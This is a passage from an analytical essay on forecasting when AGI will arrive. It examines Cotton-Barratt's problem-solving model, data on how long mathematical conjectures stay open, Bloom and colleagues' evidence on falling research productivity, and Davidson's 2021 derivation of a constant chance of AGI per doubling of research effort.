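Cotton-Barratt excluded from the law any field in which one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest. Returns in such a field jump when that discovery arrives, so they don't follow a smooth curve. For these cases he referred readers back to the single-problem model, or to a hybrid of that model and the law.

AGI looks like such a case. Suppose the 100 problems in his example are the open problems of AI research, including AGI. If AGI is equally likely to be any of the 100, then, as estimated at the outset, each doubling after the first 200 units has a 13% or 14% chance of producing AGI. But if AGI is the hundredth problem, the field can spend 2,485 units and solve the other 99 without producing it.

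Alternatively, the 100 problems might be abilities that AGI needs, since Davidson's definition allows many narrow systems to share the work. The law then holds for the abilities, but AGI arrives only when the last one is achieved. The doubling from 800 to 1,600 units adds 14 abilities but has no chance of producing AGI, and the next doubling is certain to produce it. Cotton-Barratt himself warns against judging a problem by its parts, because one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

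He still thought that the data on whole fields gave some support to his model of one-off problems. They do if AGI is a typical research problem, because when the difficulties of solved problems are spread evenly over many factors of ten, it makes sense to spread our belief about an unsolved problem's difficulty in the same way. But we can't tell from counts of discoveries that AGI is typical. In Kortum's model, the number of records also grows logarithmically, even though every draw has the same chance of passing a fixed bar.

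### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A more direct test needs many yes-or-no problems, with the dates they were posed and solved. Mathematical conjectures come close to meeting this need. The research group AI Impacts collected those it could find on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used the list to estimate the fraction of conjectures still open at each age. The method, a Kaplan–Meier estimate, also uses unsolved conjectures, counting one still open after 40 years as 40 years without a solution.

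An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. On this curve, the chance of a solution is about 0.6% every year, however old the conjecture is. The chance per doubling of age rises from 14% between the ages of 25 and 50 to 45% between 100 and 200. Taken at face value, this counts against a Pareto distribution of waiting times, under which the chance per doubling would be constant.

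Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had already shown why such a fit can mislead. They dated 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 resolved and 84 still open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so most were recent and few could have stayed open for centuries. This growth largely hides the true distribution of waiting times. Hisano and Sornette also suspected that the list omitted many conjectures settled within a few decades, since a conjecture often becomes famous by resisting proof.

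They tried several curves and preferred an exponential with a 1% chance per year, mainly for its simplicity. It fitted slightly better than the rest, but the differences were not significant. The table gives the chance per doubling of age implied by Bergal's curve and by three of theirs. The lognormal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, much like the hump that Cotton-Barratt replaced with a box. The Burr distribution has a long tail like that of a Pareto distribution.

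| Age of a conjecture still open | Bergal, exponential | Hisano and Sornette, exponential | Hisano and Sornette, lognormal | Hisano and Sornette, Burr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 years | 14% | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| 50 to 100 years | 26% | 39% | 38% | 24% |
| 100 to 200 years | 45% | 63% | 51% | 25% |

Hisano and Sornette's three curves give nearly the same chance for the first doubling but different chances for later ones. On the Burr curve, the chance per doubling is almost constant, and 144 conjectures were too few to reject that curve. The data therefore suggest a constant chance per year but don't establish it.

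Forecasts from such data are therefore imprecise. An article in *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP, a famous open question about the limits of efficient computation, would be solved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette, responding to that article, estimated 41%. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024, which is unsurprising under either estimate.

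These curves all measure age, while Cotton-Barratt's model concerns resources. The number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, so we can relate the two by assuming that the effort going into each conjecture grows by 2% a year from the day someone poses it. A steady chance of a solution per year then gives a roughly steady chance per doubling of total effort only for old conjectures. With Bergal's half-life, the chance of a solution during the next doubling is about 5% at age 10 and 17% at age 100, and it levels off near 19%.

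But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If mathematicians spread evenly over the open conjectures, the effort on each one may not have grown. A steady chance per year would then be a steady chance per researcher-year, and the chance per doubling would rise as steeply as in Bergal's column. The choice between the two rules depends on how many people worked on each conjecture, which neither data set records.

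Kang and colleagues looked at 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs had taken. If each conjecture had received more and more attention, and every researcher-year had the same chance of success, that time should have fallen. Either later researcher-years were less productive or the attention was spread over more conjectures. It is hard to tell which from a sample that includes only solved problems.

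AI may soon provide a better test by increasing the work done on open problems much faster than population growth did. In August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced that its then unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If effort suddenly multiplies, a constant chance per year implies no surge in solutions, a constant chance per doubling implies a moderate surge, and a constant chance per researcher-year implies a large one. The comparison would still require a way to convert a model's work into researcher-years.

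## 2017–2020: measuring the fall in research productivity

We need to know how many people worked on a problem to distinguish a constant chance per year from a constant chance per doubling, and the lists of conjectures don't include that number. Bloom and colleagues counted workers, but for measured outputs rather than yes-or-no problems. Their study was released as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It provides most of the evidence for step 1 of the inference, and against the assumption in Romer's model and many later ones that research productivity is constant.

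### Counting researchers by what they cost

Few industries publish how many people work on a particular goal, but many publish what they spend. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers.

If an industry spends $50 million on research in a year when such graduates earn $50,000 on average, it has 1,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $120 million when they earn $60,000, it has 2,000. Dividing by consumer prices instead would count a rise in researchers' real pay as extra research. The method also converts spending on laboratory equipment into researchers, and it counts someone who earns half the average as half a researcher. So if a growing field has to hire less talented people at lower pay, the count rises more slowly than the headcount.

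They then divided the output's growth rate by this number. They had no spending figures by disease for most of the medical research, so they counted scientific publications instead.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known result concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, this is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed this rate was constant from 1971 to 2014.

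To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, which also do other research, they estimated the semiconductor portion from the share of each firm's patents that concerned semiconductors. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the 43 years.

Put the number in 1971 at 1,000, which is an invented figure that makes the division easy. The calculation is

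1971: 35% / 1,000 = 0.035% per researcher

2014: 35% / 18,000 ≈ 0.0019% per researcher.

Research productivity in increasing chip density fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. In 1971, doubling the density took 1,000 people two years, or 2,000 researcher-years. In 2014, it took 36,000 researcher-years. The average fall was 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years.

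Because the growth rate is the same at the start and the end, all of this fall comes from the rise in effort, so the figure of 18 depends on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues got factors between 8 and 26 for the industry, depending on how they treated the conglomerates and the equipment makers. For Intel alone the factor was 347, but Intel was a young company at the start, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its own growth accounts for much of that.

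### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The table gives the main results. The crop figures outside brackets are based only on research into better seed, and those in brackets also include research into protecting crops from weeds and pests. The disease figures outside brackets are based only on publications about clinical trials, and those in brackets are based on all publications about the disease.

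| Field | Output | Period | Rise in effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | growth of total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000–2014 | 23-fold | −5.1% |
| Semiconductors | growth of chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn | growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold (5.3) | −9.9% (−6.2%) |
| Soybeans | growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold (7.3) | −7.3% (−4.4%) |
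| Cotton | growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 11-fold (1.7) | −3.4% (+1.3%) |
| Wheat | growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 6-fold (2.0) | −6.1% (−3.3%) |
| New drugs | number approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold by 2007 | −3.5% |
| All cancers | years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14-fold (3.5) | −5.1% (−0.6%) |
| Breast cancer | years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 16-fold (5.9) | −10.1% (−6.8%) |
| Heart disease | years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24-fold (5.1) | −7.2% (−3.7%) |
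| 469 listed firms | growth of sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% |

Total factor productivity, in the first row, is the part of economic output that extra workers and machines can't account for. Research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of 41, because research effort rose by a factor of 23 and growth slowed by a factor of less than two.

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They grew by about 1.5% a year and showed no sign of speeding up as research expanded. Cotton is the one exception to the general fall in research productivity, and only when the research count includes crop protection. Crop research is also hard to interpret because some of it only stops yields from dropping as pests adapt, so it counts as research effort without raising measured yields.

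Bloom and colleagues measured progress against a disease in years of life saved. They multiplied the share of deaths that the disease causes, the average years its victims lose, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, shortens each victim's life by ten years and becomes 5% less deadly, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05, or 0.1 years per person. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

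The firms come from Compustat, a database of companies listed on American stock markets. Research productivity rose in about 12% of the 469 firms and changed by less than 1% a year, in either direction, in only 4%. But company sales are a rough measure of ideas. Young companies tend to grow faster than old ones regardless of what their research produces, so some of the decline may be due to the firms ageing.

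### How steeply productivity falls

A yearly rate of decline mixes up two things, how fast the field advanced and how much harder each advance made the next one. To separate them, Bloom and colleagues wrote research productivity as

α · A^(−β)

where A is the technology level, α is a constant and β (beta) is the steepness of the fall. Each 1% rise in A lowers research productivity by about β%. This is the idea production function again, with φ = 1 − β.

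Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A. For semiconductors that is 7/35, or 0.2. For the US economy it is about 5/1.5, or 3.4 using unrounded figures. Semiconductors have a much lower β even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. It fell quickly because chips improved so much and the industry kept expanding its research to improve them. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the expansion worthwhile.

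The same exponent gives the gain from a doubling of cumulative effort. When A has been growing for a long time, it is proportional to R^(1/β), so doubling R multiplies A by

2^(1/β).

The next table applies this to their estimates, from the mildest fall to the steepest.

| Field | β | φ | Gain in A from one doubling of cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3,100% (32 times the old level) |
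| Firms, stock market value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 116% |
| Firms, sales or sales per worker | 1.1 | −0.1 | 88% |
| Firms, employment | 1.8 | −0.8 | 47% |
| Cotton, seed research | 2.5 | −1.5 | 32% |
| US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 | 23% |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | −2.7 | 21% |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | −2.8 | 20% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | −3.5 | 17% |
| Soybeans, seed research | 6.3 | −5.3 | 12% |
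| Wheat, seed research | 6.8 | −5.8 | 11% |
| Corn, seed research | 7.2 | −6.2 | 10% |

β is also the number of times cumulative research effort must double for A to double. For chip density, β is 0.2, so density doubles with about 15% more cumulative research. For corn yields, β is 7.2, so doubling them takes roughly 150 times as much. A forecaster who borrows a value for AI therefore has to decide whether AI research is more like chip design or plant breeding. Doubling cumulative research raises A by 3,100% with the chip value and by 10% with the corn value.

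The estimates are imprecise even within a single field. The smallest industry-wide measure of semiconductor research gives a β of about 0.14, which implies that doubling research effort raises density about 150-fold. The largest gives a β of about 0.22, which implies an increase of about 24-fold. The formula magnifies differences in β when β is small, because β is in the denominator of the exponent.

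If more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and average pay then rises more slowly than the cost of a researcher of fixed ability. Dividing research spending by average pay therefore overstates the number of researchers in later years. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried adding 1 percentage point to annual pay growth. For the US economy, β drops from 3.4 to 2.5, which raises the gain per doubling from 23% to 32%. For semiconductors, β stays at 0.2. They also allowed for duplicated work by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises the amount of useful research by only about 68%. Research productivity still falls in nearly every field, at roughly three-quarters of the original speed, but for all cancers combined it now rises slightly if research effort is measured by all publications.

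Cotton with crop protection is missing from the table because its β is −0.9. Taken literally, this means that research gets easier as yields rise, and that yields would become infinite after a finite amount of research. This implausible result shows that forty years of data on one crop can't support much extrapolation.

### What the estimates assume about step 2

The conversion above gives every doubling of cumulative effort the same proportional gain, as step 2 requires, because the equation has a single β for a field's whole history. Bloom and colleagues calculated each β from average growth rates over several decades, and an average doesn't show whether early doublings brought the same gain as later ones.

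Research productivity for all cancers and for breast cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas new ideas may become easier to find before they become harder. In the US economy, research productivity fell by a factor of nearly five between the 1960s and the 1980s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. In a field only a few decades old, research productivity could still be rising, and a β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) estimated from corn or semiconductors would then have the wrong sign.

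The conversion also requires cumulative effort, but the study measured effort per year. The two are interchangeable only after effort has grown steadily for a long time. In a field that has only recently started to expand, cumulative effort can grow much faster or more slowly than yearly effort.

### New drugs and one named drug

The row for new drugs stands out because its output is a count of successes. Bloom and colleagues counted how many new molecular entities (drugs that are not versions of an existing one) the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, and by 2014 were down by a factor of five from 1970.

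The chance that a particular drug is approved can stay constant while the number of approvals per researcher falls sharply. So although each approval is a yes-or-no event that takes more and more work, that trend doesn't by itself connect step 1 to step 3.

Suppose researchers are looking for eleven drugs. In every 1,000 researcher-years, they have a 10% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 1% chance of finding the eleventh, a treatment for a rare nerve disease. At the start, they can expect 10 × 0.1 + 0.01, or 1.01, successes per 1,000 researcher-years. Once they have found the ten easy drugs, they can expect 0.01, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 101. The chance of finding the treatment for the nerve disease is still 1% per 1,000 researcher-years.

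The count falls because each success removes an easy target from the list. A drug that nobody has found is still on the list, so this process can't lower the chance of finding it. The eleventh drug will probably arrive sooner if the researchers who finished the easy drugs now join the search for it. It could also arrive later, if the few promising approaches to the nerve disease have all failed while approvals elsewhere continue. Approval figures are consistent with either case, and research productivity figures are similarly consistent with AGI becoming more or less likely.

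The fall also has causes that have little to do with how hard drugs are to find. Bloom and colleagues mention research by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that pharmaceutical firms increasingly repeat one another's failed research. If a firm spends years on a compound that a rival has already abandoned without disclosing it, approvals per researcher fall even though the remaining drugs are no harder to discover. The count of approvals also treats all drugs as equal, although only two or three of those approved in a typical year become commercial successes.

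### Why percentages?

In *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, DeLong (2017) accepts that research is getting harder by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. An innovation now adds less to people's wellbeing partly because they are so much richer than before, and he finds this unsurprising.

The choice between measuring percentage growth and absolute growth matters most for semiconductors. If transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about three million. An effective researcher in 2014 raised density by an eighteenth of the percentage that one did in 1971, but added over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip. Measured in absolute terms, ideas have become much easier to find.

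In most of the other fields, however, research productivity falls in both percentage and absolute terms. Technology in the US economy roughly tripled while research productivity in percentage terms fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. Corn yields no more than doubled, and the absolute gain per researcher in seed research fell at least 25-fold. The absolute gain also falls for every other crop estimate in the table, since they all have φ below 0. DeLong's question therefore weakens the most famous example but has little effect on the rest.

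Bloom and colleagues used percentages because the models they wanted to test predict percentage growth. Governments would like to know whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed growth rate, because if so, a permanent subsidy for research raises growth permanently. That reason has no bearing on AGI, where the question is when a technology will reach a given level. The date a chip first holds a billion transistors is the same whether we plot progress in percentages or in transistors.

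Alston and Pardey (2022) raise a similar objection in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, using detailed evidence from American agriculture. They argue that the result depends on defining ideas so that a steady flow of them means steady percentage growth. Under a different definition, the same farm data need not show that ideas are becoming scarcer.

### Do these fields represent research in general?

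The study could include only fields whose output had been measured in the same way for decades, such as chips and crops. This excludes a field that works for forty years towards a single result. Its growth rate is zero until the result arrives, so its research productivity is also zero. When the result arrives, the growth rate is undefined because there is no earlier level from which to calculate a percentage. This definition of research productivity therefore can't describe a search for a threshold event unless someone first finds a measure of partial progress.

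Bloom and colleagues accept that their industries are only case studies, so they also studied firms and found the same pattern. But the firms are unusual too, because they are all listed companies that report research spending, and they are disproportionately large manufacturers. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, on the grounds that innovation can't have caused the decline. When Bloom and colleagues put such firms back in and treated their growth as 1% a year, research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year, compared with 11.1% in the main sample.

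A more serious gap concerns research that creates new kinds of product. Research productivity may fall within each technology, such as steam engines or semiconductors, while inventing the next one gets no harder. Bloom and colleagues respond with figures for the whole economy, which would include the benefits of new technologies. Economic growth did not speed up, despite the 23-fold rise in research effort.

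They concede that inventing new kinds of product could be as productive as ever without the totals showing it, if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products and the number of inventors stayed the same. They think this unlikely, because in a growing population with constant returns to invention, some of the extra researchers should have moved into it. Still, none of the single-field measurements covers the invention of new kinds of product, and the first AGI would arguably be more a new kind of product than an improvement to an old one.

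### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Growth may also fail to track the production of new ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that the study's equation makes the growth of any productivity measure a direct function of the number of researchers. Anything else that slows growth, such as companies taking longer to adopt new methods, therefore looks like a fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention two such possibilities themselves. Established firms may be doing more research to protect their position in the market, and cuts to basic research may have made applied research less effective.

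*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms to examine separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. The average number of patents per unit of research spending rose, and a given percentage increase in research went with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship was fairly steady throughout. However, the part of firms' growth not explained by their patents declined.

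If this is right, Bloom and colleagues measured a real decline but misidentified its cause. However, patents per researcher can rise even while ideas are getting harder to find, because firms can divide one invention among several patents or patent trivial things to obstruct competitors. Two of the findings count against this explanation. The steady relationship between patents and growth is hard to explain if the typical patent has become much less valuable. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, from 2025, also found little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. Neither finding is decisive, since firms that patent more may also grow faster for other reasons, such as better management.

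EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* considers what the disagreement means for AI systems that do research. If Bloom and colleagues are right, low gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, and the economy needs a very large supply of artificial researchers. If the obstacle arises after ideas are found, adding researchers will do less to remove it.

The date of the first AGI depends more on the step from research to ideas than on the step from ideas to growth, because a laboratory could build a system that meets Davidson's definition years before the system affects national productivity. The patent results are therefore more relevant than the figures for the whole economy, and they are evidence against step 3. When successes per unit of research hold steady or rise, each doubling of cumulative effort produces at least about twice as many successes as the previous doubling.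 Drug approvals are evidence for step 3, with far fewer successes per researcher than in 1970. A forecaster estimating the chance of AGI from a count of successes would have to explain why AGI is more like a drug than a patent, and would still face the problem of the eleventh drug.

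## 2021: the derivation of a constant chance of AGI per doubling of research

In his 2021 report, Davidson derives the chance of AGI from research productivity without counting successes. He uses Jones's equation to work out how AI's technology level, A, rises with research, then assumes a link between A and AGI. His conclusion depends far more on that assumption than on the data about chips and crops.

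### From research effort to technology level

The derivation starts from Jones's idea production function,

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where L is now the number of AI researchers and φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ leaves technology on the left and effort on the right:

(dA/dt) / A^φ = δ · L.

The next step is to integrate, which means adding up each side over the whole history of the field. On the right, the number of researchers at work each year adds up to cumulative effort, R. On the left, the total is A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ), minus the value of the same expression at the start. If the field began with almost no technology, that starting value is close to zero and we can drop it, so

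A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) · δ · R.

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − φ) then gives

A = k · R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k = [(1 − φ)δ]^m.

(Davidson's report has a misprint at this point. In one line the exponent applies to R alone, when it should apply to the whole product (1 − φ)δR. The next line gives k correctly, so the slip doesn't affect the result.)

Step 2 of the inference is that doubling R multiplies A by 2^m, however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and every doubling of research quadruples the technology level. With the same m, a 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%.

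Dropping the starting value matters because new fields usually inherit technology from older ones. AI research began with mathematical logic and the digital computer already in place. Suppose φ is 0.5, a field inherits a technology level of 1, and one unit of research is the amount needed to reach that level from nothing. The exact solution is then A = (1 + R)². Doubling research from 0.1 to 0.2 units raises A by 19%, doubling it from 1 to 2 by 125%, and doubling it from 10 to 20 by 264%. The gain approaches 300%, the quadrupling in the formula, only when the field's own research far outweighs what it inherited. Early doublings in a young field therefore bring less progress than later ones, even if Jones's equation is exactly right.

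### The equal-chance assumption

Davidson then brings in AGI by assuming that each 1% increase in A has a constant probability of leading to it. A 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage, so each 1% increase in R must also have a constant probability of leading to AGI (step 3).

To put this in symbols, let s be the chance that AGI does not arrive while A doubles, given that it has not arrived before. A doubling of R amounts to m doublings of A. The chance of getting through all of them without AGI is s^m, and so

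chance of AGI per doubling of R = 1 − s^m.

Neither R nor A appears on the right-hand side, so the chance is the same for every doubling. If s is 90% and m is 2, the chance is 19%.

Unlike Cotton-Barratt's box, the assumption sets no upper limit on the research needed, so the chance doesn't rise as failures mount.

### What falling productivity contributes

The derivation requires φ to be below 1, and the value of φ determines m. The next table shows the effect of different values of φ, based on some of the estimates derived from Bloom and colleagues' data. For illustration, it uses a 10% chance of AGI arriving each time A doubles.

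| Source of φ | φ | m | Chance of AGI per doubling of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 0.8 | 5 | 41% |
| Invented example | 0.5 | 2 | 19% |
| Invented example | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| US economy | −2.4 | 0.29 | 3% |
| Corn, seed research | −6.2 | 0.14 | 1.5% |

The chance per doubling differs nearly 30-fold between the top and bottom rows, but stays constant within each row as research accumulates. So a steeper fall in research productivity lowers the chance but doesn't affect whether it is constant.

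If φ is exactly 1, each researcher-year raises A by the same percentage, so the equal-chance assumption gives a constant chance per researcher-year rather than per doubling of research. Davidson dismisses this case because φ would have to equal 1 exactly, and because the history of research points to a φ below 1. The productivity data matter to his argument mainly because they rule out this case.

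Even so, the rule is useful in practice only if φ is well below 1 or the chance of AGI per doubling of A is very small. If φ is 0.99, m is 100, and with the same 10% chance per doubling of A, the chance of AGI in a single doubling of R is above 99.99%. That chance is still constant, but a forecaster would never expect to see a second doubling without AGI.

The value of φ doesn't affect Davidson's own forecast, because he estimates the chance of AGI for each rise in R directly from the history of other technologies, without needing to know how far A rises. The forecast would be the same whether AI research resembled chip design or plant breeding. He takes only a growth rate for research effort and the evidence that φ is below 1 from Bloom and colleagues, so his forecast would also be the same if research productivity had fallen twice as far in every field they studied.

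### Equal percentages or equal amounts

Davidson acknowledges that the equal-chance assumption is not trivial. He names a simple alternative, in which equal absolute increases in A have the same chance of bringing AGI. Going from 10 to 11 would then be as likely to produce AGI as going from 100 to 101, although the first is a 10% improvement and the second is 1%.

Suppose again that φ is 0.5, so that A quadruples with each doubling of research. If A starts at 1, it rises to 4, 16 and then 64, gaining 3, 12 and 48. On the alternative assumption, each doubling therefore contributes four times as much to the chance of AGI as the one before, even though the field and its falling productivity are the same under both assumptions.

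The next table applies the alternative to every field, starting from a 1% chance in the first doubling. Under Davidson's assumption, every entry would be 1%.

| φ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| −1 | 1% | 1.4% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| −6.2 (corn) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

In a field like corn breeding, the two assumptions give nearly the same forecast, because a doubling of research raises A by only 10%, so equal percentage increases are close to equal absolute increases. In a field where research is more productive, they soon give opposite forecasts. The evidence on research productivity therefore shows how much depends on the choice between the assumptions, but not which one to choose.

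Davidson links the alternative to a constant chance per researcher-year. That follows only if φ is 0, as in the second row, where each researcher-year adds the same amount to A. As the field advances, the chance rises if φ is above 0 and falls if φ is below 0.

Davidson prefers percentages mainly because he is deeply unsure how much research AGI will take. In a note to his report, he says that a constant chance per researcher-year puts almost all the probability within a tenfold or hundredfold range of effort. We can check this with his formula. With one virtual success, there is a 25% chance each that AGI takes less than a third of the median effort or more than three times the median, so half the probability lies within a ninefold range. A field that grows by 11% a year covers that range in 21 years. Davidson doesn't think anyone in 1956 could have justified so much confidence in one particular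 period of about 20 years.

This is a good reason to reject a constant chance per researcher-year, but it also makes the derivation look unnecessary. Someone that unsure already assigns a roughly constant chance of AGI to each doubling of research, as Cotton-Barratt showed in 2014 without A, φ or any data on productivity. Davidson's derivation shows that this belief fits a standard economic model, but the model isn't independent evidence for it.

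A second reason is easier to test. Davidson thinks each 1% rise in technology brings a similar amount of qualitative progress, and his impression is that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with successive rises. He notes that the scientific workforce has grown exponentially in many areas since about 1950, while neither productivity growth nor the rate of life-changing discoveries seems to have sped up. If both have been steady, the number of breakthroughs per 1% rise has been steady too.

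Even if that is true of breakthroughs in general, it need not be true of one breakthrough chosen in advance. In Kortum's model, the number of records for each 1% rise in quality is also steady, but the chance of exceeding a fixed level of quality rises from one doubling to the next. Davidson must also assume that AGI is no more likely to come late in the series of breakthroughs than early.

Davidson also objects to how a forecaster who assumes a constant chance of AGI per researcher-year would respond to a long run of failure. After 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, the forecaster would be as optimistic about the next year as ever. If effort grows by 11% a year, each year adds about a tenth to all previous work, so the estimate for the next year settles at about 10%. Davidson finds this unreasonable, and most people would probably agree. But he concedes that the forecaster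 could avoid it by giving some weight to other rules and shifting towards them as failures mount. The objection therefore counts against being certain that the chance per researcher-year is constant, but still allows it as one possibility among several.

Davidson also tried a compromise in which a trial is a 1% increase in the number of researchers working in a given year. This allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers within a year, but not to research accumulated over many years. He found its forecasts plausible but couldn't connect it to Jones's equation in any simple way.

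### Which scale to measure on

The percentage rise in A depends on what A measures, and the same program can have more than one sensible measure. A translation program might get 50% of sentences right, then 90%, then 99%. If A is accuracy, it rises by 80% and then by 10%, so the equal-chance assumption makes the first improvement about six times as likely as the second to bring AGI. If A is the number of sentences the program gets right for each one it gets wrong, it rises ninefold from 1 to 9, then elevenfold to 99, so the same assumption makes the two improvements about equally likely to bring AGI.

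Some changes of scale are harmless. An engineer could measure chips by the number of transistors along one millimetre instead of the number in a square millimetre. The new measure is the square root of the old one, and a 1% rise in it is a 2.01% rise in the old. The chance for each 1% rise roughly doubles, but half as many such rises fit into each doubling of research, so the chance per doubling of research stays the same. This works for any power of A. (The value of φ does change. For semiconductors it drops from 0.8 to 0.6, which is another reason not to compare φ between fields that use different kinds of measure.)

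If we replace A with its logarithm, the chance of AGI per doubling of research is no longer constant. With φ at 0.5, three doublings of research raise A from 4 to 16, 64 and 256. The base-2 logarithm of A, which counts how many times A has doubled from a level of 1, rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, or by 100%, 50% and 33%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each time this logarithm doubles, it has a 10% chance of arriving during the first doubling of research, 6% during the second and 4% during the third.

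An exponential scale has the opposite effect, making each doubling of research more likely to bring AGI than the last. If the measure is e^A, adding a fixed amount to A raises the measure by a fixed percentage. Applying Davidson's assumption to e^A is therefore the same as assuming that equal absolute rises in A are equally likely to bring AGI, which is the alternative he rejects.

Using only scales on which Jones's equation holds doesn't narrow the choice enough. In a field with φ at 0, each researcher-year adds the same amount to A. On the exponential scale, each researcher-year adds the same percentage, so Jones's equation still holds, but with φ at 1. Research productivity in the same history is therefore falling on one scale and constant on the other, so DeLong's question about why economists measure growth in percentages matters here too. Chips and corn at least have customary units,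 but Davidson doesn't name a measure for AI.

His assumption has one advantage over the alternative. If equal percentage increases in A have equal chances of producing AGI, a forecaster who can't decide between a measure and its square will reach the same conclusion with either, whereas assigning equal chances to equal absolute increases would give different answers. That makes percentages a natural choice for someone who knows very little about how A should be defined, though it doesn't show that they are right.

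A forecaster could also define A as whatever scale makes the equal-chance assumption true. The earlier assumption, that A grows as a power of R, would then be the doubtful one. The chip and corn studies don't support it, because they measured density and yield, and nobody knows how those relate to a scale defined by the chance of AGI.

### The central estimate

To turn the rule into a forecast, Davidson needs a first estimate of the chance of success. He begins with calendar years and asks how likely AGI was to arrive in the first year of research. He compares AGI with four groups of past achievements and goals:

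- Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. In 11 successful cases, the median time to completion was 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he gives AGI about a 25% chance in its first century, or 1/300 in the first year.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been only two, the chance should be below 1/130.
- High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. To avoid predicting an implausible number of successes, he suggests a limit of 1/100.
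- Mathematical conjectures, which suggest about 1/170. These have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant.

He chooses 1/300 and regards anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 as reasonable. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. Epoch AI says in its guide that the choice of comparison groups greatly affects the final conclusions.

Davidson next converts years into research effort. He supposes that 1/300 would be right for a field whose cumulative effort grows at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3% a year. A 4.3% rise in R then has an initial chance of 1/300 of producing AGI. Counting these rises as the trials, instead of his 1% steps, is simpler and gives the same result. A doubling takes about 16 or 17 rises of 4.3%, so the chance of AGI in the first doubling is about 5%, a little below the 6% he states.

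He assumes that AI research in fact grew by 11% a year. Each year then contains

ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.48 trials.

From 1956 to the end of 2020, 64 years of research make about 159 failed trials. From then to the end of 2036, another 16 years make about 40 more. With one virtual success, the estimate for the first of these 40 is 1/(300 + 159), or 1/459, for the second it is 1/460, and so on. To get the chance that all 40 fail, we multiply the chances of failure:

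458/459 × 459/460 × … × 497/498 = 458/498.

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%.

The table shows how Davidson's result changes if one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Trials are calendar years | 4% |
| AI research grows by 3% a year | 3% |
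| AI research grows by 21% a year | 11% |
| A typical field grows by 8.6% a year | 5% |
| First estimate of 1/1,000 | 3% |
| First estimate of 1/100 | 13% |
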